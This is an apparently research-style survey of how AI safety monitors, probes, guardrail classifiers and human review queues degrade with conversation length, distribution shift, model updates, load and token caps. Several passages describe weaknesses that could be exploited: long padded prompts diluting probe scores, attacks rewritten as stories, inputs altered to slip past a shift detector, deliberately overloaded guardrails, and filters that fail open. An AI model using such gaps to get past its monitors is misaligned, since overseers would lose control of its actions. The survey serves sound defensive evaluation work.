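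In one test, the leak was obvious, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. Both TV and TV_H were 1, so a perfect score was possible. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the 39.1-point shortfall came entirely from evidence they didn't use. When Xu added an instruction for seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

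Xu then varied session length from 2 to 64 turns. With one transcript and a TV of 0, length made no difference because the monitors were already performing at chance, and the average score stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%.

In another version, seven monitors also received a second run of the same request, made with a different customer's data in the system, and a rule to block the answer if it differed between the two runs. The evidence was now available at every conversation length, so a decline would mean a monitor had stopped using it. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns and ended barely better than chance. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points.

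The average score of the seven monitors declined smoothly, although no individual monitor's did. If two monitors lose 39 points and five don't change, the average falls by only 11. Scores on short sessions didn't predict which two would drop sharply, so an operator would have to test each monitor at the session lengths it will handle. The sessions were synthetic and the models are old, so the result is better evidence that monitors differ than of how current ones perform. In practice, a token limit could also cut off part of a transcript, and the evidence would again be missing.

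### Safety over many turns

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safety rules. OpenAI attributed this to parts of the model's safety training degrading as the conversation grows. The statement contained no failure rates.

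*TRACE* (2026) points out that small risks at each turn add up over a long conversation, as they do over repeated attempts, even if the model is no more likely to fail at later turns. If every reply has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsafe, 39% of conversations will contain an unsafe reply within 100 turns. To measure a decline, testers therefore need to report the failure rate at each turn as well as the share of conversations that ever fail.

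*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses a method from medical statistics for this, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The estimated share of conversations still safe after turn t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

where nᵢ conversations were still safe before turn i and dᵢ of them failed at that turn. Conversations that are still safe when the test ends, after ten turns in this case, count as censored. If d/n rises from turn to turn, later turns are more dangerous. If it falls, the model may still be weakening, because the most vulnerable conversations fail first, as the easiest requests do under repeated attempts.

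Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, ran much longer tests on three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, and Llama Guard 4 labelled the replies. The table gives the share of replies that it judged unsafe:

| Model and subject | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
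| GPT-OSS-20B, medical advice | 10% | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical advice | 0% | 57% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical advice | 15% | 62% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% |

Most of the rise in failures came early in the conversation. For Gemma on medical advice, the slope was about 0.9 logits per doubling of the number of replies up to the sixth reply and 0.4 after that. Both slopes are gentler than the gradual filter's 1.1, but Gemma started with a 15% failure rate, so it soon had little protection left.

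The study doesn't show that length alone caused the decline, because the simulated user was persistent and earlier unsafe replies stayed in the conversation, where they may have led to more. Salmani and Lewis found that the user's messages generally became less overtly harmful while the replies became less safe, so more overtly harmful messages don't explain the decline. A useful control would be a long harmless conversation with the harmful request only at the end.

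Another weakness is that the labels came from Llama Guard 4, which missed 45% of harmful samples even at 256 words in tests by Chen and colleagues. It may have missed many unsafe replies here too, or flagged harmless ones because the rest of the conversation was hostile.

A large drop can also happen from one turn to the next without an adaptive attacker. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models the same 500 medical conversations, each with three messages written in advance. In the first message, the user described a serious illness, announced a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asked for help with medication. The other two asked for similar help in a different way. The share of unsafe replies was 26% at the first turn, 63% at the second and 53% at the third. Two physicians checked a sample of 400 conversations, and the automated labels matched their agreed verdicts 94%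 of the time.

Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later became unsafe, ranging from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 72% of conversations contained an unsafe reply. That share would have been about 87% if failures at the three turns had been independent, so the failures were concentrated in some of the conversations. The fall at the third turn shows that turns aren't equal units of stress, since the result depends on both what the user asks and the conversation's length.

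*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tests models in five-turn conversations with simulated children and summarises each model's decline with a slope and a worst-case drop. The worst-case drop can reveal a cliff that the slope averages out. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when a simulated user kept suggesting wrong answers to medical questions, larger models were good at keeping a correct answer but much worse at keeping a correct decision not to answer. Refusal training depends on similar persistence, so how well a model holds to facts may be a poor guide to how well it holds to refusals.

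OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It didn't specify whether this was a share of replies or of whole conversations. If it was a share of replies and failures were independent, only about 8% of 50-reply conversations would be free of failures at 95% reliability.

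OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so a relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Neither result would show how long a conversation runs before the remaining failures begin.

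## Data unlike the training data

Testers can measure length in tokens or turns, but distribution shift has no natural unit. If a filter trained on English chat messages receives Swahili, computer code, or requests about a new kind of fraud, it is unclear how far along the horizontal axis of a degradation curve to place each one.

Researchers have built scales of how far data differs from the training data using a ranked series of test sets, a statistical distance, or a controlled mixture of old and new data. Some of these scales can't show a cliff edge even when a safeguard has one.

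### Three ways to build an axis

The simplest approach is to test a safeguard on several collections of prompts, from familiar to unfamiliar. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts on all but one of 18 collections, then tested them on the one left out, doing this for each collection in turn. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.997 on test prompts from the same collections as its training prompts, and 0.912 on prompts from a collection it had not been trained on.

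Many of the collections contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A probe could therefore label prompts correctly by detecting a collection's style, without detecting an attack. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time.

Accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points, depending on the collection. Results like these show where a safeguard is weak, but little about whether the decline is gradual or sudden, because the order of the test sets is a matter of judgement. If testers rank the sets by how badly the safeguard does, the failure curve will always climb, and its jumps will depend on which sets they included. They need to order the sets by something that doesn't depend on the results, such as when people wrote the prompts.

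A statistical distance gives the axis a number. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the smallest shift that pushes its average loss to an unacceptable level y:

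I(y) = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average loss under Q is at least y

Here P is the original distribution of the data, Q is a shifted one, and D is the KL divergence between them. I(y) is a failure threshold measured in KL divergence. The tester only has to decide how much loss is acceptable, which is easier than guessing how large a future shift will be.

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful prompts. The first misses 1% in every language. The second misses half of the harmful prompts in Swahili, which make up 2% of the total, and none in other languages. Changing the mix of languages can't raise the first filter's miss rate, but the second's rises to 10% if Swahili grows from 2% to 20% of harmful prompts. The KL divergence of that shift is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.98), or about 0.30.

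KL divergence becomes infinite if the new data include anything that had no chance of appearing in the old data. The method therefore covers only changes in the proportions of data the tester already has, and cannot measure a shift to an entirely new language. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) uses a distance that also counts changes to the data points themselves. One example is a search for the smallest change that raises a classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%.

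The KL axis also can't show a cliff edge if the curve plots the worst possible loss at each distance. If a shift of size 2d raises the loss by some amount, mixing the shifted data half and half with the original data gives a shift of size d or less that raises it by half as much. Doubling the distance can therefore at most double the rise in the worst loss, so the curve can't stay flat and then jump.

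In a controlled mixture, the tester replaces a known share m of the old data with new data. If a filter judges each prompt separately, its miss rate is

(1 − m) · p_old + m · p_new

where p_old and p_new are its miss rates on harmful prompts from the two sources, and m is the new source's share of those prompts. This is always a straight line, so testing intermediate mixtures adds nothing. A mixture can reveal a cliff edge if the safeguard judges many prompts together, or if the tester mixes old and new material within each input, as Chen and colleagues did when they surrounded harmful samples with Wikipedia text.

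### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared how ten publicly available guardrails, which are filters built from language models, performed on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Most of the new prompts were harmful requests, often disguised as ordinary business or research questions.

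All nine guardrails in Young's comparison were less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, partly because a smaller share of the new prompts were harmless. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns of this table correct for this difference, using Young's overall figures and assuming that each guardrail's false-alarm rate was the same on both sets.

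| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

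Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on public prompts, but its accuracy fell by 57 points on the new prompts, and the fall remains after correcting for the change in the mix of prompts. That change accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, 6.5 points, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. In 11% of its responses, it began to answer the prompt instead of classifying it. The new set has only 145 prompts, so each accuracy figure for it has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the test can't establish which guardrail is the most stable.

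Even Qwen3Guard's 57-point loss doesn't establish a cliff edge, because it compares only two sets of prompts and nobody has measured how far the new prompts are from the public ones. If the distance is large, the loss could be part of a gradual decline. To find out whether performance falls gradually or suddenly, a tester could rewrite the same harmful requests in ten stages, from blunt to thoroughly disguised. People would rate how well disguised each version was before it was tested on any guardrail.

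The cause of the fall is also uncertain. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts, in which case it could do badly on almost any new prompt, even one similar to them. Young acknowledges that he can't distinguish this explanation from overfitting to a style of prompt or from a real difference between the two sets.

### How a probe combines its scores

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token when processing a prompt. A probe converts each token's activations into a score and combines the scores to classify the prompt. This takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

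*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code, many of which were close to a million tokens long.

The simplest probe averages the token scores, so harmless tokens can outweigh harmful ones in a long prompt. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each, all others score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A 100-token prompt averages +0.2, so the probe flags it. A 1,000-token prompt with the same 20 harmful tokens averages −0.88 and passes.

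An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens in a prompt. A formula called softmax makes each token's weight proportional to e^s, where s is the token's importance score. If harmful tokens score 5 points higher than the rest, each gets about 148 times as much weight as a harmless token. Twenty harmful tokens then receive 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a million-token prompt, because the longer prompt has so many more harmless tokens.

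The team's MultiMax design takes the highest token score and ignores the rest:

score = max₁ + max₂ + … + max_H

Each of the H terms is the highest score from one of the probe's H scoring rules, called heads. Harmless padding can't lower a maximum, but every extra token is another chance for an accidental high score, so long harmless prompts can set off false alarms. As a compromise, the design the team selected for further tests takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token has less influence.

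| How the probe combines scores | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, AI-rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Softmax | 0% | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Softmax, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9% | 1% | 29% | 36% |
| Softmax in training, maximum in use | 44% | 8% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
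| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% |

The selected probe did almost as well on long attacks as the one trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. The probe trained with a softmax but run with a maximum caught nearly every attack, but only because it flagged so much that it would have interrupted 44% of harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues write in one place that softmax probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results the probes raise no false alarms and miss 88% of attacks. The main comparison covers only short and very long prompts, so it doesn't show how the miss rate rises in between. For a single prompt, the verdict flips at the length where the score crosses the cut-off. The closer together those lengths are across many prompts, the more abruptly the average miss rate rises.

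The new designs helped less with other kinds of shift. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a filter, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. The team calls the rewriting test adaptive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro made only one attempt per request and got no feedback, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. A cascade that sends the probe's uncertain cases to a larger model lowered overall error, but the team does not claim that its methods stop adaptive attackers.

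### Cut-offs that don't carry over

A probe's cut-off also depends on the data the developer used to set it. On new data, the probe may still rank harmful cases above harmless ones while all its scores shift up or down. A fixed cut-off then catches too few attacks if the scores fall, or flags too many harmless cases if they rise.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this with an AI agent that read tool results containing hostile instructions. The agent made ten attempts at each task, and probes predicted whether each attempt would carry out those instructions. A task counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the alarm. Cut-offs meant to give false alarms on 10% of tasks gave them on 18.7% to 20.0% in the test. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with a cut-off set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did something unsafe.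 Gao had required at least 40 such tasks and so considers the test too small to be conclusive.

### Probes after a model update

Another kind of shift can occur when the developer updates the model a probe monitors. The activations used as the probe's input can change even if the prompts stay the same.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated updates by adding random noise to the list of numbers that a small language model produces for each online comment. A toxicity classifier's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 without noise. It dropped by less than 5% at noise levels below 0.01, but at 0.028 it was about 0.50, which is no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching confidence might not have noticed the failure.

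Sahoo and colleagues understate how much noise the classifier withstood before this apparent cliff edge. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as 2% of the vector's length, or a turn of about 1°. In their formula, however, 0.02 is the typical noise in each of the vector's 896 numbers. The total noise has length 0.02 × √896, or about 60% of the original vector's length, and turns the vector by about 31°.

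The team also added one fixed vector to every comment's numbers and found an AUC near 0.5 again. This result is hard to explain, because adding the same vector to every comment should change all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking almost intact. The experiment may contain an error, so it is weak evidence for a cliff edge.

Real updates did less damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them, unchanged, after updating the models in 12 ways. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests the model should refuse. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update, and counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

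Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%, and about 14% of the probes then had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. The median drop after fine-tuning was only 0.04 to 0.06, so an average would have hidden the worst failures. Probes for private information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse.

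Duan could partly predict these drops before testing the updated model, using facts such as the type of update, the layer the probe read, and how well the probe originally separated the two classes. The target was to beat simple averages from similar past cases by at least 0.05 in rank correlation. The predictions met this target for a new update, a new type of probe and a new family of updates, but not for a new model. The study included only two models, which gave little basis for predicting results on another. An operator could use these predictions to decide which probes to test first, but would still have to test the rest.

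The damage was also repairable, because the updates had moved the signal without erasing it. Duan ran the same unlabelled text through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the unchanged probes to the mapped activations. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 damaged cases. The standard for repair was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or rise above 0.70, but most recovered nearly completely.

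The study doesn't show whether the decline was sudden, because Duan tested each model only before and after its update. Testing the same probe on copies of the model saved during fine-tuning would produce a degradation curve, with training steps as the stress variable.

### Detecting a shift from live scores

An operator rarely knows right away whether a filter's verdicts on live traffic are correct, but can see its scores immediately. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether the scores reveal a shift. The method uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares recent scores with a fixed reference sample:

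D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 55% of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. Leong set this limit by running the method on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift.

In the main test, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Leong tested four classifiers and five kinds of shift in 800 runs. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the source changed and raised none on a matching stream with no change. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change, when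 about 40% of the window was from the new source.

Those delays apply to a sudden and complete change. For one classifier, Leong also mixed in the new prompts gradually, up to a fixed share of traffic, and tested 30 streams at each share. The alarm sounded in 57% of the streams at a share of 15%, 87% at 20% and all of them at 25%. Here a controlled mixture does produce a steep curve, rising by nearly 4 logits per doubling of the share between 15% and 20%, because the monitor evaluates many prompts together.

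Ordinary variety in harmless prompts can also trigger the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using similar mixed traffic to reset the alarm's limit lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator therefore needs representative traffic to set the limit, and may have to reset it when the service attracts new users.

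The monitor detects changes in a classifier's scores, which can occur without any loss of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would have triggered the alarm. An attack that makes harmful prompts look safe, however, may hardly change the scores. Leong tested this with 22 prompts altered to fool one of the classifiers, and its monitor gave no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs. The sample was small, and truncation removed the altered part of four prompts, but the result shows that the monitor can miss serious failures, such as harmful prompts that a classifier scores as safe.

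To measure accuracy, someone has to label recent prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 contains about five harmful ones, far too few to estimate a miss rate.

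## High volume and limited review capacity

The people who would label those 5,000 prompts often have other work, such as investigating a monitor's alarms. A safeguard can correctly judge every case it examines and still fail because it runs out of time, computation or reviewers. An ordinary accuracy test does not detect this failure, because the tester waits for every verdict. The stress variable here is load, the amount of work that arrives per hour or per second.

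### Delay in a queue

Suppose a team can review 100 alarms an hour. If μ is the number of reviews possible per hour and λ is the average number of alarms per hour, the mean time in hours from an alarm to the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ)

This is the textbook result for the simplest queue, in which alarms arrive at random, review times vary randomly, and the team reviews cases one at a time, in order. Cases wait even when λ is below μ, because alarms sometimes arrive in bunches and a busy team has little spare time to clear them.

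In the same model, the chance that a review finishes after a deadline d is e^(−(μ − λ)d). The last column of the table uses a deadline of ten minutes.

| Alarms per hour | Mean time to finish | Later than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 0.02% |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 85% |

Increasing the number of alarms by only 19%, from 80 to 95, raises the share of late reviews from 4% to 43%, even though the reviewers make no mistakes. That is a slope of about 12 logits per doubling of alarms, more than twice the slope of the steep filter described earlier.

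Above 100 alarms an hour, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. At 110 an hour, a team that starts with an empty queue has about 80 cases waiting after eight hours, so a new alarm waits 48 minutes. If alarms then fall to 90 an hour, the team needs another eight hours to catch up.

A filter's false-alarm rate largely determines how close reviewers are to this limit. The two generations of Constitutional Classifiers described earlier flagged 0.38% and 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that is about 158 flags an hour with the older filter and 21 with the newer one. If the same team had to review every flag, it would fall further behind each day with the older filter, but would finish each review in 45 seconds on average with the newer one.

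### Testing software under load

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, part of the company's published guidance on running reliable services, recommends increasing the load on each component until it breaks, and beyond. A well-designed server rejects the extra requests and keeps handling the rest at nearly its full rate, while a badly designed one crashes and its traffic moves to other servers, which may then crash too.

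Google also advises testing how a service recovers. In one of its examples, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 doesn't help, because each server that restarts immediately receives more requests than it can handle. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. The degradation curve is therefore different as the load falls, and a test that only raises the load, such as a step-stress test that stops at the first failure, will not measure recovery.

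Retries can make an overload worse. If three layers of software each try a failing request four times, one user action can produce 64 attempts at the layer below. A few slow requests can also block many fast ones. Google describes a service that receives 1,000 requests a second, normally takes a tenth of a second on each, and can process 1,000 at once. If 5% of the requests hang until a 100-second deadline, the service would need capacity for 5,000 at once just to hold those, and about 80% of all requests fail. A filter that occasionally takes minutes to return a result could cause the same problem.

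The number of requests is often a poor measure of load. Google's *Handling Overload* explains that some requests can take far more computing resources than others and that the mix can change suddenly, so the company usually measures capacity in processor time. Similarly, a million-token prompt takes a safeguard far more computation to check than a short question. A filter that keeps up with 1,000 short prompts a second may fall behind at a much lower rate when users start pasting in long documents. Testers should report tokens or computation per second as well as the number of requests.

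A service approaching its limit can drop some requests, which engineers call load shedding. It can also switch to a planned mode that does less work per request, for example by searching only part of a database. Google calls this reduced mode graceful degradation, a narrower meaning than decline in proportion to stress. Its engineers give each request one of four levels of importance and reject the least important requests first.

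Load shedding is riskier for a safeguard than for other services, because the operator has to choose between dropping a request, which leaves a user without an answer, and dropping only the check, which removes the protection. An operator could rank checks by importance, so that an agent's attempt to delete a database is always checked and a request for a recipe may not be. But attackers may learn which requests go unchecked.

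Some of Google's advice for overloaded servers, such as the suggestion to handle the newest requests first, doesn't carry over to reviewing alarms. Someone who has waited ten seconds for a search result has probably given up, but an alarm about a possible attack is still important after an hour. A newest-first rule could leave the oldest alarms unreviewed for as long as the overload lasts.

Google also warns that code that rarely runs often doesn't work, and recommends regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise it. A safeguard's reduced service also needs to be tested for accuracy. If an operator plans to switch to a smaller filter during busy periods, the operator needs to measure how often that filter misses harm and raises false alarms.

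### Verdicts that never arrive

A monitor can also run out of computation on a single case. Reasoning models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and a developer can cap the total number of tokens to save money. If the hidden reasoning reaches the cap, the visible reply is empty.

Leong measured how often this happened when OpenAI's o3 rated the risk of an input from 0 to 1. At a cap of 46 tokens, half of the harmless inputs received a valid score. For harmful requests with an added attack string, the corresponding cap was 117 tokens, which replaces an earlier estimate of 154 that Leong withdrew. Both curves follow the formula

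P(valid score) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

where T is the cap, T₅₀ is the cap at which half of the scores are valid, and k is the steepness. The fitted k was 0.173 per token for harmless inputs and 0.047 for attacked ones. These values give the following shares:

| Cap in tokens | Harmless inputs with a valid score | Attacked inputs with a valid score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6% | 2% |
| 60 | 92% | 6% |
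| 117 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 164 | over 99.9% | 90% |

For harmless inputs, halving the cap from 60 to 30 tokens raises the failure rate from 8% to 94%, a drop in performance about as abrupt as the steep filter's. A developer who tuned the cap on ordinary traffic might choose 60 tokens and never notice that the monitor almost always failed on attacks. The true share of attacked inputs that get a valid score at 60 tokens may be lower than 6%, because none of the ten attacked inputs got one at any cap up to 70 tokens.

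The experiment was small, with 10 to 20 inputs of each kind at each cap, and tested only o3 at its low reasoning setting. The attacked inputs also differed from the harmless ones in length, content and the added string, so Leong can't tell which of these made o3 use more tokens.

In a larger test of 100 inputs, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores when capped at 16 tokens. With a cap of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores respectively, and separated harmful from harmless inputs perfectly. The models were equally able to recognise harm in both cases, but the 16-token cap cut them off before they gave an answer.

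Software can hide this failure by replacing an empty reply with a default score. Leong's program recorded empty replies as 1.0, the highest risk. In an early comparison with a 16-token cap, 12 of 31 models therefore seemed to rate every input as dangerous, and Leong first suspected a side effect of their training. He later retested nine of the 12, allowing at least 200 tokens, and their valid scores for harmless prompts averaged zero. The broken monitors would have scored perfectly on a test with only harmful prompts.

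Leong discusses the opposite default, treating an empty reply as safe, only as a hypothetical case. At a 16-token cap, a monitor with that default would miss every attack but never raise a false alarm, so it would look excellent on ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless.

Testers can avoid both errors by counting "no verdict" as a separate outcome and reporting how often it occurs for harmful and harmless inputs. A larger token cap reduces the problem but may not remove it. Even when allowed at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten attacked prompts.

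### When one layer overloads the next

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe scores every prompt. The system allows prompts below a lower cut-off and flags those above a higher one. To save computation, it sends only the prompts in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes the final classification.

Kramár and colleagues report that sending 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, referring 8% of them would cost about one twelfth as much as checking them all, so the one-fiftieth figure probably comes from a setting with fewer referrals or shorter prompts.

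These results come from fixed test sets. In live use, the number of referrals also depends on how much traffic arrives and how the probe's scores are distributed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 prompts arrive each minute and the language model can check 100 of them. The probe's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system refers scores between 1.4 and 3. New kinds of harmless prompts then push all the scores up slightly.

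| Rise in scores (standard deviations) | Share referred | Referrals per minute | Effect on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 79 | Mean time of 3 seconds |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 95 | Mean time of 12 seconds |
| 0.2 | 11.3% | 113 | Backlog grows by 13 a minute |
| 0.4 | 15.4% | 154 | Backlog grows by 54 a minute |

A rise of 0.4 standard deviations in the scores nearly doubles the referrals, and a rise of only 0.13 fills the language model's capacity. The probe's accuracy might change very little, so testing each layer separately would show a gradual change in the probe and no change in the language model. Only a test of the whole cascade under load would reveal the cliff edge. A 27% rise in traffic would also fill the language model's capacity, even if the scores did not change.

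An overloaded cascade could fall back on the probe alone, using a single cut-off. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, their selected probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash alone, so this fallback might be acceptable for a short time. The loss of accuracy would be larger for attacks disguised as stories, which the probe missed twice as often as Flash did.

When an overloaded safeguard falls back to its fast check alone, the effect depends on how the developer tuned that check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade for the company's coding agent, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower check reasons about whatever the fast one flags. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full cascade blocked 0.4%. But the full cascade missed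 17% of dangerous actions in a set of only 52 real cases, compared with 6.6% for the fast check alone. If the slower check became overloaded and the fast check's verdict stood, false alarms would rise about 21-fold, but fewer dangerous actions would get through.

### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes no fallback verdict is available, and the system has to fail open or fail closed. At 95 cases an hour, the review team described earlier would leave up to 43% of cases without a verdict if it gave up on any that took more than ten minutes. The actual share would be somewhat lower, because abandoning late cases frees time for others. Failing open would let through the harmful cases among those without a verdict, and failing closed would block the harmless ones.

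Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fails open. If the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the ordinary success code, and only an error entry in the filter's results shows that the content wasn't filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry.

Claude Code's auto mode mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, the system blocks an action if the classifier is overloaded or returns an unreadable reply, and the agent usually tries again. The agent can still read, search and edit files in the user's working directory, because those actions don't need the classifier. If the conversation is too long for the classifier, the system asks the user to approve the action, or stops the run if no user is present.

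One advantage of failing closed is that users notice and complain. The harm it does depends on what the system blocks. Delaying the deletion of a database for five minutes does little harm, but a blank reply to someone in a mental health crisis could do a lot. Many services will therefore need different rules for different activities, as in Claude Code. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can deliberately overload guardrails built from language models, and that capping the computation per check only forces the operator to choose between failing open and failing closed.

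### People under many alarms

Asking a person to decide shifts work to someone whose attention is also limited. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them.

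The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline had no obvious cliff edge, but even the early rate offered little protection. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Its data from real use show a similar pattern, though. Users approved 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most individual actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified, but people seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions.

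Hospitals have much longer experience with this problem, which they call alarm fatigue. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, as many as 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant. Nurses there respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift, which takes 35% of their working time. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse describes a colleague who had her back to a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff didn't notice in time. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover fully.

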